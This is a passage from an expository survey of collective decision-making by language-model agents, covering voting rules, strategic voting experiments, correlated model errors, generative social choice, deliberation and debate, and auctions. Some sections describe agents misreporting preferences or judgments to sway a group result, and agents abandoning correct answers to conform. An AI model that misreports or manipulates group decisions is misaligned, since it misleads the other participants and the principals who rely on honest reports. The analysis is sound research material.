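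A median also suits language-model agents because it tolerates some misreadings of the brief. If the finance agent mistakenly reports 6 months instead of 12, the contract still runs for 24. But the guarantee holds only when all the agents place the options in the same order along a line. The three agents may not do so for the suppliers, which differ in price, in how they handle data and in how soon they can start.

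### Ballots that depend on the list

All of this assumes that each voter has a ranking and that the ballot only records it. Yang, Dailisan and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Voting*, ran an early test of this with GPT-4 Turbo and LLaMA-2. They used 180 simulated voters per condition to repeat an experiment in which 180 students in Zurich had voted on 24 city projects. They compared results using Kendall's τ, the share of pairs of projects that two results put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It runs from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for reversed ones.

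When Yang and colleagues changed the voting method, for instance from approving five projects to ranking them, the students' collective results under the different methods had an average τ of 0.81, compared with 0.71 for GPT-4 Turbo and 0.45 for LLaMA-2. Listing the projects in reverse order gave LLaMA-2 a τ of −0.2 with its original result, which means about 60% of project pairs switched order. Reversing the list changed GPT-4 Turbo's result less, but reversing only the ID numbers moved some of its least popular projects to the top. Each simulated voter gave plausible reasons for its choices, and the shift was visible only in the totals. Yang and colleagues had no data on how the students would have reacted to a reversed list, so this part of the experiment doesn't show that people are less affected by list order.

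Written personas based on the students' survey answers brought GPT-4 Turbo's collective ranking closer to theirs, raising τ from 0.39 to 0.54. But the simulated voters followed the personas too literally. The students gave about half their votes to projects in their own district and preferred category, while the simulated voters gave those projects a larger share, so a delegate can overstate the few preferences its principal has written down.

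These models are old, but newer ones have the same weakness. Wang and Zhang found far larger shifts when the wording of a life-or-death vote changed. Whether the weakness distorts an election's result depends partly on how the errors combine. *Generative AI voting* (2026), which considers AI assistants that vote for people who would otherwise abstain, concludes that fair methods of collective choice are resilient to such biases and inconsistencies. A bias does most harm when every voter sees the options in the same order, because it then pushes all the ballots the same way. *PoliticalSim* (Onami, Takayanagi and colleagues, 2026), a simulation of elections and parliaments, shuffled the options separately for each voter. Shuffling turns a shared bias into noise, which largely cancels out among a hundred voters but not among three.

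Cho and colleagues warn that knowing which voting rule is in use may change what agents do. In their experiment, agents proposed divisions that would have improved their own position in 35% of cases under unanimity and 19% under ranked voting. The comparison is confounded because groups that needed unanimity were stuck with poor divisions that were easier to improve on. Both figures are surprisingly low, since Cho and colleagues had told every agent to maximise its own utility.

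### Whether models vote strategically

Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues designed a direct test of strategic voting by language models. A model receives its own ranking, everyone else's ballots and the voting rule, and returns a ballot. A program then checks every ballot the model could have cast to find out whether a false one would have given it a better outcome than a sincere one. The design covers 600 elections and four kinds of prompt, ranging from instructions to vote sincerely to instructions to vote strategically. It distinguishes models that miss a helpful false ballot from models that misreport when they have nothing to gain. According to Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, no peer-reviewed work had yet measured how often language models do either.

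Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit trained more than 100,000 neural networks to manipulate elections under eight voting methods. With limited information about the other voters, the networks learned to exploit Borda fairly easily but had much more trouble with instant runoff. These networks were trained only to manipulate, whereas a language-model agent has to come up with the idea of misreporting its preferences or be told to do it.

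In Onami and colleagues' simulated elections, voters cast one ballot, saw the totals and then voted again. Before the second ballot, the prompt for plurality elections discussed wasted votes, permitted strategic voting and named the likely winner. Onami and colleagues acknowledge that a move towards the leading candidates would therefore reflect this advice as well as the first-ballot totals.

The closest measurements come from matching, which assigns workers to jobs or pupils to schools based on submitted rankings. Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026), in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, found that language-model agents reported their true preferences substantially more often than people had in comparable experiments. But the agents' truthfulness did not consistently follow their incentives. Top trading cycles, a strategy-proof mechanism, did not always produce more truthful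 reports than a mechanism open to manipulation.

This suggests that the agents were often honest out of habit, not because they had worked out that honesty was safe. If the habit carries over to voting, such agents will vote strategically less often than the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem might lead one to expect, but some principals will get worse outcomes. In the plurality vote above, an honest security agent gets X, the supplier its department likes least, when it could have got Z by voting strategically.

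### Copies of one voter

Companies often poll several models because they hope a majority will be right more often than any single model. Condorcet's jury theorem supports this if the voters judge independently. Suppose three agents each have a 70% chance of being right. All three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441, so the majority is right with probability 0.784. With fifteen such agents, the probability rises to 0.95. But if the three agents always give the same answer, the majority is right with probability 0.7, the same as a single agent.

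To see what happens in between, suppose that with probability c all three give one shared answer, and otherwise they judge independently. The correlation between any two agents' errors is then c, and the majority is right with probability

0.784 − 0.084c.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. The correlation among human forecasters is typically between 0.1 and 0.3. If those figures carried over to this simple model, three language models would reach about 0.72 and three people between 0.76 and 0.78. Some correlation is unavoidable for both people and language models, since a surprising event makes every sensible forecast wrong in the same direction.

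Models from different companies still often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) analysed 2,485 pairs of models on a standard set of tests. When both models in a pair were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, and sharing a developer raised this by only two percentage points. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, so the correlation may not fade as models improve.

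In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of fifteen models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time, which is stronger evidence of correlated errors than the accuracy gap. The gap could also arise because the vote gives the weakest models the same weight as the strongest. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote cannot identify which one.

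Designers sometimes try to create variety with personas. Zhuge, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Mindstorms in Natural Language-Based Societies of Mind*, had 50 critics vote on proposed descriptions of a picture. Each critic was a copy of ChatGPT instructed to act as a member of some profession. Such instructions may well vary the critics' tastes, but a critic playing a lawyer and one playing a nurse still have the same knowledge and the same gaps, because they are the same model.

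When three departments have to share a supplier, there may be no right answer for a jury to find. Running all three agents on the same model can still affect the vote, because the model fills the gaps in every brief with the same defaults. If it happens to favour long-established firms such as Y, and no brief mentions how established the supplier should be, all three agents will give Y support that no department asked for.

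Copying agents also breaks the assumption that the electorate is fixed. A department with ten agents instead of one would win any plurality vote against two rivals with one agent each, and the extra agents would cost it almost nothing. The company therefore has to give each principal one vote, however many agents that principal runs.

### Options written during the process

Agents that write can add options to the list. In Cho and colleagues' experiment, the candidates in each round were the divisions that the agents had just proposed, plus the group's previous choice. In Briman, Shapiro and Talmon's *AI-Generated Compromises for Coalition Formation*, a language model acts as mediator. It drafts a compromise sentence for two groups, and each member votes on whether to move to a new group formed around it. The process stops once some group contains a majority. Each vote offers only two choices,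 so the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem does not apply to any single vote. However, the mediator sets the agenda, and the order of its suggestions can affect where the process stops.

New options can also split the vote. Suppose the finance and security agents each propose their own wording of Z with a new subcontractor, and the sales agent proposes X. If each votes for its own text under plurality, the vote is a three-way tie, although two of the three agents want nearly the same thing. Some rules that use full rankings, such as Markus Schulze's, prevent this when the similar options are clones, meaning no voter ranks another option between them.

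Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) argue in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* that this remedy is brittle and can be harmful. One voter who ranks another option between two near-clones is enough to remove the guarantee. As an example of the harm, they describe a language model that writes 99 neutral statements and one statement that insults a minority. If voters see the neutral statements as interchangeable, a clone-proof rule in effect treats them as one option, and the insult wins if a slight majority prefers it.

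### Generative social choice

In *Generative Social Choice*, Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) try to do without a fixed list of options while keeping a provable guarantee. They object that classical voting can only choose among options somebody has listed. The 2016 Brexit referendum, for example, offered no compromise between the status quo and a clean break, so voters could not choose one even if more of them would have supported it. The paper's method takes written opinions from many people and produces a short slate of statements to represent them.

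It asks a language model two kinds of question. A discriminative query asks how highly a given person would rate a given statement, based on what that person has written. A generative query names a group of people and a number r, and asks for the statement whose r-th highest rating in the group is as high as possible. If r is the size of the group, this is the statement whose lowest rating is as high as possible. If r is 1, only one person has to rate the statement highly.

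Suppose 100 people are to be represented by five statements. The process first finds the statement that maximises the 20th-highest rating among them. It assigns that statement to the 20 people who rate it highest, sets them aside and repeats the step with the remaining 80, and so on until everyone has a statement.

The resulting slate satisfies what Fish and colleagues call balanced justified representation. Whenever 20 people would all rate some statement 5 or higher, at least one of them is assigned a statement they rate 5 or higher. The same is true for every other rating, and the statement they would all rate that highly can be anything somebody could have written.

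The proof starts from the first time the process sets aside a member of such a group of 20. All 20 were present until then, so there was a statement that 20 of the remaining people would rate at 5 or more. The generative query must have returned a statement at least as good by that measure. Everyone assigned to that statement therefore rates it at 5 or more, including the group member who was just set aside.

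The guarantee ensures only one satisfied person in a group of 20, but the number grows with the size of the group. If 40 people would all rate the same statement at 5 or more, at least 21 of them must be satisfied, because otherwise 20 of them would form a group with no satisfied member, which the guarantee rules out. The process uses only the order of the ratings, so the size of the gap between a 4 and a 5 does not matter. However, it does compare one person's 5 with another person's 4, whereas Arrow's framework uses only each voter's own ranking.

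The proof assumes that the model answers both kinds of query perfectly. Fish and colleagues tested this assumption with GPT-4o and 100 US residents, who had written about abortion policy and rated five sample statements from 0 to 6. The model's predictions of a withheld rating were off by 0.93 points on average. When two ratings differed, it ordered them correctly 86.7% of the time. Generative queries were harder because the model struggled to identify, in a single step, which people might agree with one another. Fish and colleagues therefore used a clustering program for that task and the model only to write the statement.

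In the trial, a new sample of 100 residents judged the five statements, with 20 residents assigned to each. Of the 100, 84 said that their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one chose a rating below "well". This is good evidence that the method worked on this topic, but it doesn't show that the guarantee held, because nobody can check the slate against every statement that someone might have written.

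Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in a sequel also called *Generative Social Choice*, showed how the guarantee weakens when the model makes mistakes. They assume that its predicted ratings are always within β points of the truth and that its generated statements have at least a fraction γ of the best possible support. With β = 1, γ = 0.8 and no other errors, a group needs 25 people instead of 20 to have a claim. Even if all of them would have rated the same statement at 5, the process only ensures that one of them gets a statement they rate at 3 or more. This is a loss of 2β points, and Boehmer and colleagues proved that no algorithm using such queries can guarantee a smaller one. Because β has to cover the largest prediction error, a mean error of 0.93 does not justify setting β to 1.

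Boehmer and colleagues also built a version that works from ordinary text, such as drug reviews or residents' suggestions for a city, and limits the slate's total length. Between 5% and 19% of the statements they sampled would have given some group a valid complaint, compared with 13% to 65% when GPT-4o wrote the whole slate in one step from the same texts. GPT-4o predicted the ratings of the slates, and no reviewer or resident gave any. It used a slower method than the one inside the system, and the two methods' predictions correlated only weakly, so at least one method must often misjudge what people want.

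Other work seeks a single statement that a whole group can accept. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) applies fairness criteria to each fragment of text as a language model writes it. Chooi and colleagues instead give every group a veto in proportion to its size. A group with 30% of the voters can block a statement if its members all prefer more than 70% of the possible statements to it. Even a small minority could block the insult in their example, because its members would prefer nearly everything else the model writes. The possible statements are those a chosen language model tends to write, so the choice of model determines how much each group can block. In simulations, statements written directly by a language model also did well by this standard, but they did significantly worse when the model was poorly matched to the population.

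A platform can also open the list to new options without using a model to predict anyone's opinion. *The New Mathematics of Democracy* (2026) describes platforms such as Polis, where participants write short statements and vote on one another's. Each person sees only a small fraction of the statements, so the platform has to estimate overall support from very incomplete ballots.

For the three departments, the generative process with a slate of one would look for the proposal with the highest rating from its least satisfied agent. It might produce "Z, starting in two weeks, with our data on its own servers", which suits security and sales and may be cheap enough for finance. However, the guarantee does not require Z to offer those terms.

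## Deliberation: preferences that change through discussion

Voting rules take the rankings on voters' ballots as given. Most committees talk before they vote, and the discussion may change their members' rankings. *Democratic Deliberation and Social Choice* (List, 2017) defines deliberation as a procedure, typically before a collective decision, for promoting discussion that is substantive, balanced and civil. Substantive discussion is about the options and the reasons for or against them. The participants need not end up agreeing.

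Suppose the finance agent prefers X to Y before the discussion and Y to X afterwards. Another agent may have told it a new fact, such as that X's service had failed for nine days last year. It may already have known about the failures but compared the suppliers only on price until someone raised downtime as a consideration. Or it may have felt pressure to conform when it saw that the other two agents favoured Y. All three changes produce the same ballot, but the finance department would probably welcome the first, might welcome the second, and would have reason to complain about the third.

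An agent can learn by conforming, since two colleagues who both favour a different option may know something it doesn't. But conforming is a poor way to learn if they run on the same model and have read the same documents.

### The same weights, applied to different reasons

Bayes' rule can account for a change of mind that follows a new fact, as it did when the security agent learned about the lost records. It has more trouble explaining why an agent that already knew the facts would change its mind. *Where do preferences come from?* (Dietrich and List, 2010) proposes a model for such cases. At any moment, an agent compares options only on certain properties, called motivationally salient. The agent also has a weighing relation, which ranks combinations of properties from best to worst. Discussion can change which properties are salient, but the weighing relation stays fixed.

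Suppose that only X counts as cheap and only Y counts as reliable, meaning that its service is rarely down. The finance agent's weighing relation is

cheap and reliable > reliable > cheap > neither.

When only price is salient, only X has a property that counts, so the agent ranks X first and is indifferent between Y and Z. Once reliability is salient too, Y is reliable, X is cheap and Z is neither, so the ranking becomes Y, X, Z. The agent has learned nothing new about any supplier, and it would always have ranked reliability above cheapness if asked.

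One of the model's axioms is that making a property salient cannot change the preference between two options that both lack it. X and Z are both unreliable, so a discussion of downtime alone cannot move Z above X. But predicting a complete ranking also requires a hypothesis about which situations make which properties salient, as Dietrich and List acknowledge.

In *Dietrich and List on reasons*, Schwarz considers their model a rebranded and somewhat more flexible version of multi-attribute utility theory, which evaluates options by their properties. He objects that it doesn't explain what makes a property salient. If someone chooses coffee in a red cup over tea in a blue one, the colour of the cup predicts the choice as well as the taste does. The same difficulty arises with language-model agents, because a transcript can show that they discussed downtime without showing that it determined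 anyone's ranking.

### From talk to a single line

Some political theorists argue that discussion makes majority voting work better. Miller (1992), in *Deliberative democracy and social choice*, argued that it tends to produce single-peaked preferences, which rule out Condorcet's cycles. Dryzek and List developed the case in 2003 in *Social choice theory and deliberative democracy*. The argument runs as follows:

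1. Discussion leads the participants to see the decision in terms of one shared dimension, such as price against reliability.
2. They agree on the order of the options along that dimension.
3. Each participant settles on a favourite position and likes options less the further they lie from it.
4. Their preferences are therefore single-peaked, so majority voting produces no cycle.

Black's theorem guarantees the fourth step if the first three hold. Those three are claims about how people behave that could be false. Participants who complete the first two have what List calls a meta-agreement, meaning that they agree on what the disagreement is about even if they still want different things.

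Discussion can remove the departments' cycle without changing any agent's favourite. Only the finance agent's ranking doesn't fit the ordering of the options by price. If discussion convinces that agent to treat Z as a compromise between the other two, the cycle disappears.

The first step is the most doubtful, since the suppliers also differ in how they store data and how soon they can start. *Modelling Meta-Agreement through Deliberation*, a master's thesis by Sahrani (2025), reports a further objection by Valeria Ottonelli and Daniele Porello that someone who accepts the case for both price and reliability may start to value balance between them, which is a second dimension. One reply is that cycles can be avoided even when the options don't fit on a single line. List cites a weaker condition from Amartya Sen, which requires every set of three options to include one that nobody ranks first,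 one that nobody ranks second, or one that nobody ranks last.

### Nine polls and thirteen issues

*Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (List, Luskin and colleagues, 2013) tested the argument with data from nine Deliberative Polls on thirteen issues, with between 132 and 343 participants per poll. In a Deliberative Poll, a random sample of the public answers a questionnaire and receives balanced briefing materials. The participants then spend a weekend in moderated small groups and question sessions with experts before answering the same questions again.

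List and colleagues measured closeness to single-peakedness as the largest share of participants whose rankings are single-peaked along the same line. For the departments' cycle, that share is two thirds, because any two of the three rankings fit on a common line but not all three. The averages below are grouped by whether the issues had received little, moderate or a great deal of public attention before the poll.

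| Public attention | Issues | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low: electricity policies in Texas, tax sharing in New Haven | 7 | 0.486 | 0.627 | +0.141 |
| Moderate: broader goals for Texas electricity | 3 | 0.308 | 0.424 | +0.116 |
| High: the British monarchy, Australia's head of state, New Haven's airport | 3 | 0.751 | 0.745 | −0.006 |

The share rose by an average of 0.101 across the thirteen issues. The largest increase, from 0.515 to 0.803, was on tax sharing, where the options run naturally from full local control to compulsory sharing. In polls with enough factual questions to compare participants' knowledge, the share rose by 0.147 among those who finished better informed and by 0.052 among the rest. This difference suggests that people were doing more than copying one another. Agreement on the best option rose on only four of the thirteen issues, so participants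 were not simply converging on one answer.

An experiment within the New Haven poll makes it more likely that the discussion caused the change. Half the participants discussed the airport first, and the other half discussed tax sharing first. In each half, most or all of the increase on tax sharing came while participants were discussing it.

Preferences in the polls moved towards a pattern that makes cycles less likely. The polls do not show discussion removing a cycle at the top of a group's ranking, because on all thirteen issues one option already beat or tied with every other option before the weekend began. The participants were also members of the public speaking for themselves, with trained moderators, and none of them had instructions to win.

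### How stubborn participants can create a cycle

Rafiee Rad and Roy (2021), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and Coherent Aggregation*, reached a less favourable result with computer simulations. Participants take turns announcing their rankings. After each announcement, every listener moves to the ranking r that minimises

b × d(own, r)² + (1 − b) × d(announced, r)²,

where b is the weight that listeners give their own opinion and d is the distance between two rankings. One way to measure the distance is to count the pairs of options that the rankings put in opposite orders. Discussion tended to bring preferences closer to a version of single-peakedness that allows for ties. But when participants were strongly biased towards their own opinions, it tended to make the group's preferences incoherent.

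An example with b = 0.8 and no ties shows how this can happen. Finance ranks the suppliers X, Y, Z and security ranks them Y, Z, X, while sales starts with Z, Y, X. Y beats both other suppliers by two votes to one. Finance speaks first. Sales disagrees with finance on all three pairs, so keeping its ranking gives it a penalty of 0.2 × 3² = 1.8. Changing one pair lowers the penalty to 0.8 × 1² + 0.2 × 2² = 1.6, so sales changes one. Security disagrees with finance on only two pairs. Its penalty is 0.8 if it keeps its ranking and would be 1.0 if it changed one pair, so it keeps its ranking.

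Sales can move equally easily to Y > Z > X or Z > X > Y, and picks one at random. If it picks the second, the three agents' rankings form a Condorcet cycle. Any two agents then disagree on exactly two pairs of suppliers, which is too few to make either change its ranking, so the cycle is permanent.

With three options, no ties and this measure of distance, a participant with b between 0.75 and 0.83 changes its ranking only when it hears the exact opposite ranking. Sahrani repeated the simulations and found no cycles after discussion when b was below 0.73. When b was between about 0.73 and 0.85, even groups that began without a cycle could end with one.

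Participants in this model hear each other's rankings but no reasons. As Sahrani points out, they have no conception of the problem's structure, so they can't discover a shared dimension in the way Miller had in mind. The simulations therefore don't contradict the polls, but they suggest that agents that exchange only rankings, and concede a little when strongly opposed, may end up worse off than if they had not talked.

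The order of speakers matters too. Rafiee Rad, Braun and Roy, in *Anchoring as a Structural Bias of Deliberation*, varied the weights that participants gave one another. In groups of three, the first speaker's original ranking was the closest, or tied for closest, to the group's final ranking in 54% of runs. The figure was 25.4% for participants who neither spoke first nor carried the most weight. In groups of 26 or more, the figures were about 36% and 8%. Software can easily reduce this advantage by collecting every agent's opening position before revealing any of the positions.

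### Accepting the premises and rejecting the conclusion

Agents that exchange reasons may want the group to adopt reasons as well as a choice. Suppose they agree to buy from Z if and only if Z will still be in business in three years and its subcontractor will keep the data safe. They then judge each premise.

| | Z will last | Data will be safe | Buy from Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | Yes | Yes | Yes |
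| Security | Yes | No | No |
| Sales | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

In the discursive dilemma, each agent is consistent, but the majority accepts both premises of an argument and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that the problem extends beyond majority voting. No procedure always gives a complete and consistent set of answers if it accepts any consistent judgments, treats all participants alike, and settles every proposition by the same rule, using only the judgments on that proposition.

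If the company votes on the premises and deduces the conclusion, it buys from Z. If it votes only on the conclusion, it doesn't buy, and it has no agreed reason to give Z. List notes that the first procedure fits better with the emphasis on giving reasons, but it encourages false reports. If the sales agent wants to stop the purchase, it can claim to doubt the subcontractor. The second premise then fails by two votes to one, and the company doesn't buy.

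Further discussion may remove the inconsistency. If security convinces sales that the subcontractor is careless, the majority rejects both the purchase and the premise that the subcontractor is careful. But discussion isn't guaranteed to make the majority's judgments consistent, so the company still has to decide in advance whether to vote on premises or conclusions.

### What debate adds to a vote

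Most experiments on discussion among language models use multi-agent debate, in which several agents answer the same question, read one another's answers and reasoning, and revise their own. After one or more rounds, a decision rule determines the group's answer.

*Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg et al., 2025) compared seven decision rules while keeping the rest of the debate the same. Voting rules did 13.2% better on reasoning tasks, and consensus rules did 2.8% better on tests of knowledge. Adding agents improved the results, but adding rounds of discussion before a vote made them worse.

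In *Debate or Vote*, also from 2025, Choi and colleagues found that on seven benchmarks, a majority vote on the agents' separate answers accounted for most of the gain that researchers had credited to debate. They also proved, for a simple model of how agents update, that debate leaves an agent's expected belief in the correct answer unchanged from one round to the next.

A cruder model shows why this favours voting early. In the earlier example, three independent agents are each right 70% of the time, and their majority is right 78.4% of the time. Suppose each agent then adopts the answer of a randomly chosen member of the group, possibly itself. Each agent is still right 70% of the time, but their answers are now more alike, so the majority is right only 71.9% of the time. If they repeat this until they all agree, the majority is right only 70% of the time.

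Real agents do better than this when they can recognise a good argument, and Choi and colleagues found that nudging agents towards corrections made debate more useful. Discussion can also add little in the usual tests, because every agent sees the same question and has no private facts to share. Gao's staffing experiment was an exception, since each agent had a private fact.

Conformity explains some of the harm. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) found that debate could lower accuracy even when stronger models outnumbered weaker ones, because agents often dropped correct answers to agree with the others. *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (Weng, Chen and Wang, 2025) measured conformity directly and found that it depended on the size of the majority and on how long the agents had already interacted.

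Newer results vary widely. Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues found that agents running on two of the most recent models abandoned positions that their instructions told them to hold. By contrast, *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (2026) reports that discussion seldom changed the initial preferences of simulated group members, who mostly justified the positions they already had. Stable personas limited how far their preferences moved. In some of these groups, preferences did not change after the first round, and the result depended on whether the group decided by majority, median or unanimity. Designers therefore have to test the particular model and prompt to find out whether agents will keep their positions.

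### Changing one's mind on someone else's behalf

Debate experiments usually have an answer key, so a change of mind counts as good if it leads to the right answer. Discussion can be especially valuable when there is a right answer to find. List gives the example of a jury of twelve that must be unanimous to convict. Each juror has one private clue that is right 70% of the time, guilt and innocence are equally likely at the start, and everyone wants to convict only if the probability of guilt is above 99%.

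A juror whose clue suggests innocence can affect the verdict only if the other eleven vote to convict. If those votes reflect their clues, the combined evidence is eleven clues to one, which puts the probability of guilt at about 99.98%, so the juror should vote to convict despite the clue. But every juror can reason this way, and their votes then no longer reveal what they know. If they share their clues before voting, they all see the same evidence and reach the same verdict, and they have no reason to lie because they all want the same thing.

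The three departments want different things and would still disagree if they shared every fact. Their agents may therefore have reasons to mislead one another, and there is no correct answer to determine which of them should give way. If the sales agent switches from Z to Y because the other two prefer Y, the vote becomes unanimous but no longer reflects what the sales department wants. If an experiment used agreement as its measure of success, that discussion would get the highest possible score.

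One way to tell whether an agent switched to Y because of the facts or to conform is to run it again with the same facts but without the other agents' opinions. If it still switches, the facts were probably enough. If it switches only when it can see how the others intend to vote, it is probably conforming. Each version would need several runs.

New considerations are harder to judge because the brief may not cover them. For example, the sales department's brief doesn't mention downtime. When another agent raises it, the sales agent could ask its department whether downtime matters. The department might agree that it should have thought of downtime, or it might reply that the fair is in ten weeks and it will take the risk.

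## Auctions: values stated in money

A sales department that accepts some risk of downtime to be ready for its trade fair has, in effect, ranked two suppliers, but it has not worked out how much it would pay to have one instead of the other. A voting rule can work without that figure, but an auction needs it to compare participants' bids and charge somebody.

Auctions therefore need the most numeric input of the three families. Paxos only has to copy a value, and Borda's rule only needs an order. An auction needs amounts in a unit that all participants share, so that 10 from one bidder outweighs 7 from another. In return, the payments can make honesty worthwhile even for participants who want opposite things. An auction is meant to create value by giving the object to the buyer who can make the best use of it, so it is not a zero-sum game, as the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2020) explains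 in its background to that year's economics prize.

### Why honest bidding is safe

Suppose three bidders value an item at 10, 7 and 4. They submit sealed bids, and the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. If all three bid their values, the first bidder pays 7 and gains 3.

To prove that nobody can do better by bidding dishonestly, take a bidder with value v, and let p be the highest bid among the others. The bidder gains v − p by winning and nothing by losing, and its own bid does not affect p.

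- If v is greater than p, an honest bid wins. Any other bid above p wins at the same price, while a bid below p throws away a gain of v − p.
- If v is less than p, an honest bid loses and costs nothing. A bid above p would win, at a loss of p − v.
- If v equals p, the bidder gains nothing whether it wins or loses.

So an honest bid is at least as good as any other, whatever p is. In the example, the first bidder would lose the item by bidding 6. The second bidder can win only by bidding more than 10, and would then pay 10 for something worth 7 to it.

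*Learning in repeated auctions* (2020) points out that the result needs no assumption about how the bidders' values are distributed. Vickrey considered this a great practical advantage. When winners pay their own bids, the first bidder wants to bid just over 7 but has to guess that figure. Under the second-price rule, it only has to know what the item is worth to itself.

Vickrey also asked whether charging the third-highest bid would be better still, and concluded that it would not. Bidders would have a reason to exaggerate. If the others bid 10 and 4, a bidder who values the item at 7 could bid 11, win, pay 4 and gain 3.

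A second-price auction requires trust in the seller, who could see bids of 10 and 7 and invent a third bid of 9.99. Vickrey suggested that a trustworthy third party collect the bids, and that the seller show the winner the second-best one. According to Novikov, Akbarpour and Li later proved that an auction that maximises the seller's revenue cannot have all three of these properties: bidders bid once and simultaneously, bidding honestly is their best strategy, and the seller cannot profit by secretly breaking the rules.

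### Charging for the effect on others

The three departments are not competing for an item that one of them will take away, since they will all use the same supplier. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism extends the second-price idea to such choices. Each participant reports a value for every outcome, and the mechanism selects the outcome with the highest total. Each participant then pays the amount by which its presence reduces the total value that the others receive:

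tᵢ = maxₓ Σⱼ≠ᵢ vⱼ(x) − Σⱼ≠ᵢ vⱼ(x*),

where vⱼ(x) is participant j's reported value for outcome x, and x* is the selected outcome. The first term is the most the others could have had without participant i, and the second is what they get with it.

Suppose the departments have somehow arrived at these values, in thousands of pounds:

| | X | Y | Z | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 10 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
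| Security | 0 | 9 | 5 | 2 |
| Sales | 4 | 0 | 12 | 10 |
| Total | 14 | 15 | 17 | 12 |

The same rankings formed Condorcet's cycle, but here the amounts break the tie in favour of Z. Without sales, the other two departments would have had Y, worth 15 to them, instead of Z, worth 5, so sales pays 10. Without security, the other two would have had X, worth 14 to them, instead of Z, worth 12, so security pays 2. Finance pays nothing because Z would have won without it too.

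Finance could get supplier X by claiming to value it at 14, but it would then have to pay 13 for a supplier it values at 10. More generally, a participant cannot gain by misreporting, because its value minus its payment equals the total value to everyone minus a constant that its report cannot change. It therefore wants the outcome with the highest total value, and an honest report leads the mechanism to select that outcome. With a single item, the formula reduces to the second-price rule, so the bidder with a value of 10 pays 7, the value the others lose when it wins.

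This is consistent with the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, even though three suppliers can win, no department is a dictator and honesty is safe. The theorem concerns rules that must work for every possible ranking of the outcomes. Here an outcome includes the payments, and everyone prefers to pay less. That shared preference limits the possible rankings, as single-peakedness did for the median.

The departments also cannot simply divide the 12 among themselves. If each received a third of the takings, finance could gain by claiming 12 for X instead of 10. Z would still win, but security's payment would rise from 2 to 4, and finance would receive a third of the increase. The money has to go to someone whose reports do not affect the result, such as the company's head office.

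### What the proofs assume

Three assumptions support these results. Under *private values*, what an outcome is worth to one participant does not depend on what the others know. *Utility linear in money* means that a participant's benefit is its value minus its payment. The third assumption is that each bidder *knows its value* when it bids. (Vickrey also ruled out collusion, which is a separate problem for agents that can talk.)

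The second-price proof only compares winning at price p with losing, so it does not need full linearity and also covers bidders who dislike risk. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism does need linearity, because it adds one department's pounds to another's. If sales had only 8 thousand pounds left in its budget, it could not make its payment of 10 thousand, and the proof would no longer apply to it.

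For agents with one-sentence briefs, the hardest assumption to meet is that they know their values, because the briefs contain no amounts.

### Why the theory uses numbers

A mechanism's messages can be paragraphs, but theorists mostly study direct reports because of the revelation principle, a theorem from the 1970s.

Take any mechanism that accepts paragraphs, and suppose that each participant has a best paragraph to write, mᵢ*(θᵢ), which depends only on its type θᵢ. Now build another mechanism that asks each participant for its type, composes the paragraph that this type would have written, and applies the original rule g:

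f(θ) = g(m₁*(θ₁), …, mₙ*(θₙ)).

If a participant could gain by misreporting its type to the new mechanism, it could also have gained in the old one by submitting the paragraph another type would write. That is impossible because its own paragraph was already the best available. Honest reporting is therefore optimal in the new mechanism, which produces the same outcomes as the old one.

The revelation principle applies to any set of messages, including natural language, and lets a theorist study one mechanism in which participants report truthfully instead of every possible conversation. Numeric reports are therefore convenient but not required. A bidder's type, the private information that determines how it values outcomes, does not have to be a number either. In some recent auctions, language models bid for influence over a text as it is being written.

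The principle also implies that if no direct mechanism can meet a goal, no conversation can meet it in equilibrium either. Even if Erika and Peter negotiated over the piano in natural language for a week, Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem implies that they could not realise all the gains from trade.

However, the principle leaves out three costs that matter a great deal in practice.

Natural language can make it easier for bidders to communicate their preferences. If a seller offers 20 different offices and bidders care about combinations, each bidder has 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 combinations to value. A bidder who writes "any two neighbouring offices, but nothing on the ground floor" conveys much of this information in ten words.

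Requiring honesty can also reduce the value an auction guarantees when computation is limited. Novikov cites a result for auctions of m items in which each additional item adds less value to a bidder's collection. If the mechanism is limited to a manageable number of questions and must make honesty every bidder's best strategy, it can guarantee only a share on the order of 1/√m of the best possible total value. Without the honesty requirement, it can guarantee a share that does not shrink as m grows.

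The third difficulty is working out one's own type. The proof assumes that participants already know their types, so it assigns no value to a discussion that helps them discover what they want. The finance agent knows a sentence about cost and survival, but it has not yet worked out the type it would be asked to report.

### Values that depend on what others know

Economists have spent decades relaxing the private-values assumption. In *A Theory of Auctions and Competitive Bidding* (1982), Paul Milgrom and Robert Weber studied bidders whose estimates tend to be high or low together, as when several companies survey the same oil field. Winning suggests that the other companies found less oil, so it is partly bad news. In an open ascending auction, bidders can learn from the prices at which their rivals drop out. Milgrom and Weber showed that this format raises at least as much money on average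 as a sealed second-price auction, which raises at least as much as a sealed auction in which the winner pays their own bid.

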